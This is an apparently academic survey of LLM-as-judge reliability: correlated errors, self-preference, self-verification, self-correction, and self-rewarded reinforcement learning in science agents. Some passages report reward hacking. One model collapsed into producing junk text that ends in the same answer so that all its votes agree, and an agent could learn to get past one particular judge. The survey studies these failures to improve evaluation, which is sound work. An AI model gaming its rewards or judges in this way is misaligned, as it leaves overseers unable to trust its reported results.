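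Nine models from seven families made correlated errors in the experiments of Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors, measured against the majority view of 100 people, correlated at 0.39, which made the panel worth 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas the expected number for independent judges was less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time, although nine independent judges of this quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Differences in difficulty between the pairs explained at most about 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

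Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an even higher correlation among recent leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, making the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open models. A mixed panel of eleven judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, but its majority vote was less accurate than that of the three leading models alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%). The effective number of independent judges measures how much information the votes contain about an average, and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

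Treating every judge's vote as a separate observation affects statistical tests. In one set of comparisons with ten small models as judges, it produced a significant difference between two sets of responses in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair of responses was counted once.

The correlation among the leading models may partly come from mistakes in the reference labels, which accurate judges would all contradict. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge made its own independent mistakes on 4% of pairs, every judge would appear to be about 92% accurate and their errors would correlate at 0.46. Their errors would correlate at about 0.1 with those of a judge that is right two thirds of the time. Both correlations are close to those that Hossain and colleagues measured. They tested the effect of random label errors only on the small models, which make far more mistakes of their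 own. Label errors could also inflate the agreement that Kim and colleagues found among accurate models. Before concluding that strong judges share a blind spot, someone should check the labels on the items they all appeared to get wrong.

### Does a second model find more errors?

Even judges with correlated errors may complement each other. Song tested this with 30 Korean texts (code modules, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each text contained five planted errors. In 900 review sessions, Claude Opus 4.6 or one of three other models looked for the errors under ten conditions.

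A mixed pair of reviews, one by the same model in a fresh conversation and one by GPT-5.4, together found 85 errors (56.7%). Two fresh reviews by the same model found 64 (42.7%). The difference was statistically significant, but it does not show that the benefit came from using different models, because GPT-5.4 may be a better reviewer. On the 29 texts where Song could compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that chance could explain.

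The measurement is also uncertain. A program checked which errors each review had found, partly by searching for keywords from the Korean error descriptions. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh reviews by the same model were in English, so the program may have missed some of their correct findings. Results varied between runs too, from 45 to 57% for mixed pairs and from 30 to 43% for same-model pairs.

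The experiment's more basic limit as a test of independence is that Claude planted the errors deliberately. A model that can insert an error on purpose can probably recognise it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about mistakes a model makes because it believes something false, which we would expect it to overlook as a judge.

The experiment also allows a rough comparison between starting a fresh conversation and changing the model. Song scored reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were planted. The model that wrote the text scored 28.6% in a fresh conversation and 27.1% in the original one, not a significant difference. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh review. The effect of changing the model depended on the text. GPT-5.4 did much better than the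 writing model's fresh review on tutorials (42.1% against 24.5%), but slightly worse on code (37.2% against 40.7%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside reviewer, scored no higher overall than the model reviewing its own work.

### Liking one's own style and sharing one's own errors

Many studies of judges measure self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own output. Self-preference differs from shared error. A judge may favour its own writing style and still reject its own mistakes. A judge that applies a false rule of algebra will accept any model's derivations that use that rule, so it can share the proposer's error without showing self-preference.

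Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the models' names reduced the average by only 0.09 places, so hiding names does not prevent this preference.

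Every judge ranked the same answers, so differences in answer quality cannot explain the models' preference for their own. But this preference doesn't prove that the models judged wrongly. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, and a model could in principle be right about a merit that the others miss. The result also depends on whether the judges rank or score the answers. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale.

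A judge may favour its own answers because they are better, so comparing how it treats them with how it treats other models' answers can confuse bias with quality. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found this problem with four families of open models in *Who Judges Matters*. By this measure, Qwen judges favoured their own family by 16 points and Yi judges showed no bias, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers compared different judges on the same answers, all four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Accounting for how predictable each judge found the text reduced the estimated effect by 61%, which suggests that much of the preference is for familiar writing.

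Self-preference can also appear when questions are too hard for the judge. A model that cannot answer a question may be little better at judging answers to it, and will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by taking cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and replacing it with another model's equally poor answer to the same question. About 90% of the self-preference found by earlier methods disappeared, because the judges were nearly as likely to vote for the replacement.

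The remainder varied between models. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 19 points more often than for other models' wrong answers, while the difference for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.3 points. The overall findings were similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only replacement responses that gave the same wrong answer, so at least part of the remainder probably comes from the wording or the reasoning. Their method subtracts any mistake that the judge would accept whichever model made it, so it measures self-preference well but does not measure shared error.

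Other studies found no general self-preference. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, the models chose from ready-made sentences, so their writing style could not influence the judges. Without labels, and after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, models scored their own selections only 0.003 points higher than other models' selections. This figure excludes two judges that barely distinguished between selections, giving at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. With those judges included, the difference was 0.18 points.

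Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had rated as equally good. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference either way. The differences ranged from 31 points in favour of a model's own answers to 23 points against. More capable models were not reliably less biased. A judge could look biased in this test when it merely disagrees with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about which answers are equally good.

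These results vary too much to give a standard amount to subtract for self-preference. Finding out whether a particular judge shares a particular proposer's errors requires testing the two on answers known to be wrong.

### The proposer-by-judge test

The test needs at least two models that can both propose and judge:

1. Choose questions whose answers are known from something other than the models' opinion, such as a proof checker, an experiment or a carefully checked answer key. Use questions that resemble the judge's real work.
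2. Have every proposer answer them, and collect the wrong answers. Keep some right answers too, to measure how often each judge accepts those.
3. Remove names, conversation history and anything else that reveals the author.
4. Give every answer to every judge in random order, and record whether the judge accepts it.
5. Calculate the false acceptance rate for each combination of proposer and judge, and estimate how much higher it is when the two are the same model.

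This invented example shows the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepts:

| | A's wrong answers | B's wrong answers | C's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 65% | 40% | 30% |
| Judge B | 40% | 45% | 20% |
| Judge C | 30% | 20% | 25% |

Judge A accepts its own mistakes 30 points more often than other models' mistakes on average, while Judge C shows no difference. This doesn't show that only A is biased, because A is lenient with every model and its mistakes are hard for every judge to spot, while C is strict and its mistakes are easy to spot.

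Leniency and difficulty cancel out in a comparison of two models. Write $f_{AC}$ for the rate at which Judge A accepts C's wrong answers. The average extra acceptance on the diagonal is

$$d=\frac{(f_{AA}+f_{CC})-(f_{AC}+f_{CA})}{2}$$

For A and C this is $(65+25-30-30)/2$, or 15 points, and the other two pairs give the same result. With real data, a regression can estimate this for all models at once by predicting acceptance from the judge, the proposer, the question and whether the judge and proposer are the same model. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a medical study that used such a matrix, found extra acceptance for every model it tested.

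The test needs a fair number of wrong answers from each proposer. With 100 wrong answers per proposer and acceptance rates around 40%, the standard error of $d$ is about 5 points, so the test can detect an extra 15 points but not an extra 5. A proposer that is right 80% of the time must answer about 500 questions to produce 100 wrong answers, and one that is right 95% of the time must answer 2,000.

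How strongly acceptance supports an answer depends on the false acceptance rate for the actual combination of proposer and judge, not on $d$. If A judges its own answers, that rate is 65%. $d$ is useful for deciding whether to change judges, because it shows how much of the problem comes from a model judging itself. Switching from Judge A to Judge C would lower the false acceptance rate for A's answers from 65% to 30%, but partly because C is stricter. The acceptance rates for right answers show whether C rejects too many of them.

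A positive $d$ can arise because the judge responds to the proposer's style or because it shares the proposer's errors. To separate these causes, the tester can have another model rewrite every wrong answer in the same plain style, check that each mistake is still there, and repeat the test. If the extra acceptance disappears, the judge was responding to the style. If it remains, the judge probably shares the proposer's false belief or faulty reasoning.

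The wrong answers should also come from the search the system runs. If an agent revises its work until the judge approves, its final mistakes will be harder for that judge to catch than the mistakes in its first drafts. The tester can measure this by scoring wrong answers from both stages with the original judge and with a second judge whose verdicts the agent has never seen. If the false acceptance rate rises much more for the original judge than for the second between first drafts and final versions, the agent has learned to get past the original judge in particular.

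Even with these precautions, $d$ cannot reveal a mistake that every model in the matrix makes. If all three judges used the false rule of algebra, they would all accept the derivations that depend on it, and $d$ could be zero. Such a mistake would appear as a group of wrong answers that every judge accepts at a high rate. The test can identify this group because the correct answers are known, but in real use the system would need a check that does not depend on a language model's judgment, such as running the code, verifying the proof formally or repeating the experiment.

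## When a model verifies its own answers

The judge least likely to be independent of the proposer is the proposer itself. Developers still often ask a model to check its own answers, because this requires no second model and no answer key. Self-verification can mean several procedures, which go wrong in different ways:

| Procedure | What the model does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence with the answer | Gives an answer and a probability that it is right | Whatever made the answer seem right also raises the probability |
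| Asking again in the same conversation | Reviews its answer with the original exchange in view | It tends to stick with an answer it can see is its own |
| Asking in a fresh conversation | Judges the question and answer without the history | It still has the same false beliefs |
| Voting | Answers many times and keeps the most common answer | Agreement shows how often the model gives an answer, not whether it is right |
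| Choosing by its own score | Answers many times and keeps the answer it scores highest | The highest score is partly luck |

### Choosing the most confident answer

A model is calibrated on average if its average stated confidence equals its accuracy. Suppose a model produces eight answers, each with a 70% chance of being right, and states a confidence in each of 70% plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. This model is calibrated on average. But the expected maximum of eight standard normal draws is 1.42, so the highest stated confidence averages about 84%, even though that answer is right only 70% of the time.

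A stricter definition of calibration requires that 84% of all answers with a stated confidence of 84% be right. The model in this example fails that test, but even a model that passes it can overstate its confidence when it chooses among several answers to one question. Suppose the chance of a right answer varies between questions around 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the model's initial estimate of that chance has random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. To be calibrated, the model has to halve each estimate's distance from 70%, as in the shrinkage formula. Each stated confidence, taken alone, is then calibrated. But if the model answers the same question eight times and reports the answer with the highest confidence, its stated confidence averages 77%, while 70% of the reported answers are right. The highest confidence is inflated because it leaves out the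 evidence from the other seven about how hard the question is. Reporting the average of all eight confidences would remove the inflation.

Many systems choose among a model's answers by the probabilities it assigned to its own words, rather than by a confidence it states. The simplest rule described in *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) keeps the answer whose words had the highest average log-probability. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 32 answers to Countdown puzzles, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. On puzzles with both right and wrong answers among the 32, choosing by the model's own confidence gave a right answer 75.7% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a majority vote and 96.9% for a verifier trained for the purpose.

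Voting over many samples reduces random errors but makes systematic ones more likely to be chosen. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. The wrong answer wins a vote over 100 samples about 85% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 samples almost always.

### Seeing its own earlier answer

Researchers can hide a model's first answer when they ask it to reconsider, which they can't do with a person who remembers answering. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* to measure how much seeing its first answer raises a model's confidence. They asked Gemma 3 12B to answer 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They then asked for a final answer, either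 showing the first one or replacing it with "xx". The second prompt also contained advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

Blank advice contains no information about the question, so it should not have changed the model's confidence. With the first answer hidden, the model's confidence was only 0.1 points too high on average. When the model was asked again in the same conversation, with its first answer visible, its confidence was 21 points too high and it never changed its answer.

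Across all types of advice, the model changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. When the researchers replaced its first answer with a wrong one in a task of spotting the even number, the model changed the answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying what it saw. The effect also depended on who the prompt said had written the answer. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, the model changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden.

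When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered the model's confidence too far, by 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. For example, if a model is 75% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 56%. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave it at 27%. Telling a model that its answer is probably wrong is therefore a poor way to correct overconfidence, because it can also make the model abandon right answers. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to their answers when they could see them, but all of these models are now old, and Kumaran and colleagues did not test free-form answers.

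### Accepting its own errors about medical images

A model that judges its answers in a fresh conversation is no longer influenced by a visible history, but it can still repeat the errors it made when answering. In *Verification Mirage*, six small open models answered questions about medical images from five datasets, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The study's accuracy figures imply that they also accepted about 81% of their right ones, so their approval was very weak evidence that an answer was right. If an answer has a 41% chance of being right, approval raises that chance to about 45%.

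To find out whether these judges were especially lenient with their own errors, the researchers tested every pairing of six proposers and six judges on five datasets, with the proposers' names hidden. The 180 settings produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers.

After adjustment for leniency and difficulty, models had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer when it was their own, by a factor ranging from 2.32 (Lingshu-7B) to 8.53 (MedGemma-1.5-4B). At these ratios, a judge with a 60% chance of accepting another model's wrong answer would have a 78% to 93% chance of accepting its own.

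A preference for familiar wording could also produce this pattern, but it should apply to right answers as well. The researchers therefore repeated the test on 1,200 answers, half of them right. The models favoured their own answers in both halves, but by 7.1 points more among the wrong ones (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0). This suggests that shared error explains part of the effect. The difference ranged from −7 to +26 points across models, so the average is a poor estimate for any particular model.

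The study found no type of question on which self-verification was consistently reliable, including identifying an organ, counting objects and comparing possible diagnoses. The models did better on everyday images, where their rate of accepting wrong answers was 22 to 34 points lower than on medical images.

Having the model solve the problem again without seeing its first answer helped little. After 1,503 wrong answers, the second attempt made the same or a compatible error 76% of the time and was correct only 8% of the time. Showing the model the answer led it to accept contradictory answers. In 68 cases, an answer Phi-4 accepted had a direct yes-or-no opposite, and in 63 of them it accepted both "yes" and "no".

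The proposed repair, MirageCheck, looks for one visible detail that can decide between two answers:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the answer it accepted.
2. It sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would tell them apart, such as which side of the chest a shadow is on.
3. A fresh copy sees the image and that question, but neither answer, and records what the image shows.
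4. Another copy reads this record and picks the answer it supports, without knowing which answer came first. The original acceptance stands only if this copy picks the original answer.

MirageCheck lowered the average false acceptance rate from 71.0% to 44.8% in one of the study's tables and to 39.5% in another. The best existing method lowered it to about 59%. MirageCheck also rejected more right answers, 31% instead of 15% on one dataset, and took about nine requests per question. The extra requests alone do not explain the improvement. On the cases the researchers could compare, a majority vote over nine ordinary checks accepted 76% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 56%.

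### Self-correction since 2023

In self-correction, a model has to verify its answers and also replace the ones it rejects. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse.

Developers have since trained models to reason at length, and many of these models now check their work before they answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases don't prove that the models really checked their work, but this kind of training also made the models much better at solving problems, raising Qwen3's accuracy by 35.4 points on average.

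After the training, both Qwen families accepted more of their own wrong final answers and gained less from self-verification. Lu and colleagues suspect that a model that has already checked its work has little to gain from checking it again. The errors left in its final answer are mostly ones it has already missed.

The same training made the models better at judging answers from other model families. Across 21 trained models, gains were smallest when a model verified its own answers, somewhat larger when the judge came from the same family, and largest when the judge came from a different family. More accurate models did not gain more from checking their own answers, and they tended to accept a larger share of their own wrong answers.

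The gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, where checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. For questions of fact, a model needs the same knowledge to check an answer as to give it.

*Do I Really Know?* (2026) trained models to verify their factual claims and to decline to answer when unsure. Although a model from a different family can be better at judging an answer, the training worked less well when the examples of verification came from a different family. The trained model then kept answering when it should have declined, perhaps because the examples reflected the other model's knowledge.

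Repeated self-correction can still reduce accuracy. In *Verification Mirage*, the six models revised their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, and 88% of the initially wrong answers led to at least one false acceptance. With MirageCheck as the judge, that share dropped to 43%, but accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost where it began.

### Training on self-assigned rewards

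In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives rewards for some of them, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the rewarded ones. In mathematics, the reward usually depends on whether an answer matches a known correct one. Some researchers have used the model's own judgment instead, so a mistaken judgment changes the model as well as the choice of answer.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority voting as the reward. Their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answered each problem 32 times, and every answer that matched the most common one earned a reward of 1. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. If the model currently gives the majority answer with probability $p$, the best response to the reward is to give it with probability

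$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to its current behaviour. With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. The formula contains nothing about whether the answer is right, so the model becomes almost certain of whatever it was already most likely to say.

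Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer can raise accuracy at first, because that answer is right more often than a randomly chosen one. Shafayat and colleagues roughly doubled their model's accuracy on competition problems this way, and on two of three training sets it did about as well as a model trained on correct answers. On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question, which earns the maximum reward because all 32 answers agree.

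He et al. found the same rise and fall with five kinds of self-assigned reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because each extra word lowers the product of probabilities. Rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. They also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases it only became more certain of its initial answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

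The remedies either limited the training or used a judge that the training could not change:

- **Stopping early.** Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the training problems with their correct answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. This kept most of the gain.
- **Fixed labels.** They also took the majority answers from the original model and never updated them. Training was more stable and reached similar accuracy.
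- **Easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of the hardest set avoided collapse for three passes through the data.
- **Other views of the question.** *Co-rewarding* (2025) reduced collapse by comparing answers across differently worded versions of a question, and by separating the reward from the model in training.
- **Small training sets.** In He and colleagues' experiments, the model stayed stable over 600 steps with up to 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more.

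In a surprising variant of the last result, He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all of its initial majority answers were wrong. Its answers to these problems became consistent, and none of the majority answers were correct, yet its accuracy on other competition problems rose. They suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which training on one problem also pushes the answers to others in the same direction, so collapse gets worse with more problems. Removing that common push prevented collapse in a restricted setting, but the full network collapsed in another way and lost accuracy.

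A reward based on checking can stay useful for longer during training than one based on agreement. When He and colleagues had models verify their own Countdown solutions, the rewards became less accurate around step 200 as the model exploited weaknesses in its checking. Their accuracy then recovered, and real performance kept rising throughout. Countdown is a favourable case because checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. Even so, a base model succeeded with only one of two verification prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

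### When self-verification is worth its cost

An extra check is useful only if it indicates whether an answer is right better than the confidence signals already available. One such signal is the probability a model assigns to an answer when picking it, which takes no extra computation to record. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared this probability with a separate check by the same model. The study measured how often each method gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would score 50%.

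| Model and benchmark | Average log-probability of the answer | Separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 55.5% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 56.2% | 36.3% |

ARC-Challenge contains hard science questions, while TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions. The check may fail on TruthfulQA because a model that holds a misconception will also approve answers based on it, though Phalod warns that the benchmarks differ in other ways too. TinyLlama's check was worse than guessing. In many cases, the answer's log-probability was a better signal when Phalod used the total instead of the average per token, and it then often beat the separate check.

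Self-verification is most likely to help when checking is much easier than solving and the model has not already checked its work. If a program can do the check, as in the number puzzle Countdown, running the program is cheaper and more reliable than asking the model. For factual questions and medical images, the same money is usually better spent on a different judge or on looking up the answer.

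A developer can find out whether the check helps a particular system by testing it on a few hundred questions with known answers. The fair comparison is between the accuracy of the answers that pass the check and that of an equal number chosen by the probability available without the check, because any stricter filter can look good compared with no filter.

Anyone who reports a self-verified result should include:

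- the procedure, and whether the model could see its earlier answer or knew that it was its own
- the number of answers sampled and all of their confidences, not just the highest
- the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that the model accepts when it judges its own work
- the accuracy before and after the check, and the share of answers it discarded
- the number of rounds of revision, with the accuracy after each one
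- whether training rewarded the model for confidence or agreement with itself, since a high level of either may then be only a product of that training

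## Judging the claims of automated science agents

An automated science agent can propose ideas, run experiments, write a paper about them and review that paper. It can therefore judge its own work at several points, and an error it misses at one point carries over into the next.

| Step | Usual judge | What inflates the claim | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking ideas | A language model that reads the text | Ideas that sound better than they are | Carrying out a random sample |
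| Choosing among experiments | An internal judge that sees the results | Selection on test scores, as Luo and colleagues found in two AI scientists | Data the agent cannot read |
| Reviewing the paper | An automated reviewer | Repeated revision, or a choice of reviewers | Experts on the question |
| Writing up | The agent itself | Leaving out reruns and failures | The full log |

### Tournaments and refinement loops

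Automated science agents usually start evaluating their hypotheses before running any experiment. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes how The AI Scientist revises its ideas by reflecting on them. Several systems, including Google's AI co-scientist, rank hypotheses in a tournament where a language model judges each match.

A tournament only compares hypotheses with each other, so one of them finishes first even if all are false. More matches reduce the noise in the ranking, but they neither reduce nor reveal the judge's shared errors. Suppose the true merit of the hypotheses has a standard deviation of 1 point, and so does the judge's shared error. After enough matches to remove the noise, the winner of sixteen looks 2.5 points better than average but is only 1.25 points better. With a hundred hypotheses, the winner looks 3.5 points better but is only 1.8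 points better. The larger tournament finds a better hypothesis but overstates its merit by more.

Other systems test hypotheses on data. POPPER, the sequential testing system, is given its hypothesis, while ExperiGen also proposes its own. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes ExperiGen's two agents. A Generator proposes a hypothesis, for instance about what makes an online argument persuasive. An Experimenter chooses and runs a statistical test, and the Generator uses the result to refine the hypothesis, for up to $T$ steps. ExperiGen accepts a hypothesis only if its p-value is below the significance level divided by $T$.

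This Bonferroni correction is insufficient because the Generator writes each refinement after seeing results from the same data. It is also applied to each starting idea separately, so false discoveries can add up over a long run.

Sengupta and colleagues therefore also looked for evidence outside the loop. Data scientists manually reviewed ExperiGen's discoveries and judged fewer than 5% of them false, compared with 20 to 25% for earlier methods. Professors reviewed 25 hypotheses and rated 88% of them moderately or strongly novel. The best evidence is an experiment, run with a consumer brand, that tested hypotheses about what makes visitors fill in a sign-up form. Sign-ups increased by 344%. They were new data, and no language model had to score them. But the experiment supports only the hypotheses it tested.

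### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

A judge that reads only an idea has to guess how well it will work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how reliable such guesses are. They took research ideas about language models that expert reviewers had already rated, 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human researchers. They randomly assigned each idea to one of 43 researchers within the topics that researcher preferred, without saying whether a person or a model had proposed it. Each researcher ran the experiments, which took 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers rated the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

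| Average rating (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The overall rating fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ones. Scores for AI ideas fell significantly more on all four measures. They ended up below those for human ideas, but that difference was not statistically significant when each idea was counted once.

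The winner's curse, in which ideas picked for their high ratings later score lower, probably doesn't explain this fall. Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random, so the first ratings did not influence which ones the researchers carried out, and luck should roughly average out over 24 ideas. Subtracting the change in ratings for the human ideas, which accounts for other causes such as stricter reviewing of finished papers, leaves a fall of about 1.35 points specific to the AI ideas.

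Selection at an earlier stage could still have contributed. If an agent keeps the ideas that a language model rates highest, and human reviewers favor the same features in the written proposals, the reviewers' first ratings will share the model's errors. A second reading of the same text would not reveal those errors.

Picking the top-rated idea would add the winner's curse to this fall in ratings. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between first and final ratings, and a moderately negative one for the excitement of AI ideas. If the correlation were 0.1, the best-rated of 24 ideas would start about 1.95 standard deviations above average but would be expected to finish only 0.2 above.

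In the first round, reviewers often assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that an idea would be exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements". In the second round, almost all of them considered the actual results. They also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs, which first-round reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

Some AI-generated ideas were also too ambitious for a small project. One included an evaluation of a model's answers by native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer called a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the project for this. Researchers dropped human evaluations in this way from six AI-generated ideas and from no human ideas, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

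The size of the gap may not carry over to current agents. The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, and the model that produced the AI ideas is now old. Researchers also spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the others, although reviewers rated both groups about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

Li and Chen found a related problem in a blind study of 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained the version of an idea that its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, even when it could search the literature, though some of those rewrites may have been better.

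### Tuning a system to please a model judge

Judging ideas is hard to study because the truth is usually unknown. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, avoided this problem by using two benchmarks that list the performance of every neural network in a fixed family. The models proposed claims such as "this design change helps more when that other setting is low", which a program could check against the benchmark's complete results. Of the possible claims, 198 of 1,740 were true on NAS-Bench-201 and 41 of 296 were true on HPOBench.

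Yang and Shi then used a language model to improve the harness, meaning the prompts and steps that guide the model proposing the claims, so that the claims would get higher ratings for novelty and quality. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, was the judge. They compared the new harness with a single request for ten claims, using 24 new runs of each. The last column shows how much the combined rating rose, on a scale from 2 to 20, when the judge rated all the runs again.

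| Proposer and benchmark | True claims, single request | True claims, tuned harness | Change in judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, NAS-Bench-201 | 79% | 43% | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, NAS-Bench-201 | 87% | 28% | +0.62 |
| GPT-6 Astra, NAS-Bench-201 | 69% | 26% | +0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, HPOBench | 82% | 43% | +1.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, HPOBench | 90% | 42% | +1.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra, HPOBench | 89% | 35% | +0.46 |

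The judge's ratings rose in every case, but precision, the share of claims that were true, fell by 46 to 68%. The higher ratings were not due to luck, because they appeared in new runs that were not used for tuning. The tuned harness had banned two types of claim because "experts find them obvious", and these were the types most often true. The remaining claims were also less accurate on HPOBench, where 35 to 43% were true, compared with 80 to 96% of comparable claims from a single request.

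A second judge, GPT-6 Astra, detected part of the problem. It rated the tuned harness's claims higher for novelty but lower for quality, so their combined rating rose by at most 0.33 points. These results all come from one harness produced by one round of tuning, and another attempt might have done less damage.

The same project shows that repeated testing can miss a flaw in a measure. To find out which claims were surprising, Yang and Shi first asked a panel of language models only how likely an effect was to be higher under a given condition. They treated all the remaining probability as the chance of a lower effect, although much of it was the chance of no consistent difference, so no true claim of a lower effect could count as surprising. Three preregistered stages used this measure and seemed to show that Claude models made more surprising discoveries if they could run small experiments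 first.

In an external audit, Yang and Shi then questioned how the panel had given its probabilities. When they asked about all three outcomes, the benefit disappeared in three of the four combinations of Claude model and benchmark, and the result for the fourth was inconclusive. New runs and preregistration had made the earlier results less likely to be due to chance, but had not corrected the error in the measure.

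### A model that chose well among its own claims

Yang and Shi's main positive result goes against the general worry about self-evaluation. Without outside feedback, Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted 30 claims in another harness and then chose ten in a separate request. It was told to keep claims that it rated at least 55% likely but predicted other models would rate below 50%.

The study scored each run by how many more of its claims were true than a panel of other models expected:

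$$R=\sum_h (T_h-\pi_h)$$

$T_h$ is 1 if claim $h$ is true and 0 if it is false, and $\pi_h$ is the panel's probability for the claim, adjusted to match how often such claims are true. A claim that the panel considered 30% likely adds 0.7 if it is true and subtracts 0.3 if it is false.

When the model drafted claims and then selected ten of them, $R$ was 2.87 per run, compared with 1.10 when it produced ten claims in a single request. Precision rose slightly, from 79 to 83%. The selection step seems to be responsible for the increase in $R$, because choosing ten claims at random from the same drafts gave an average of only 1.32.

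Yang and Shi selected this harness from 19 harness evaluations, where its estimated gain over eight runs was 1.98. They then tested it in 24 new runs, so the figure of 1.77 is not inflated by the luck that helped it stand out.

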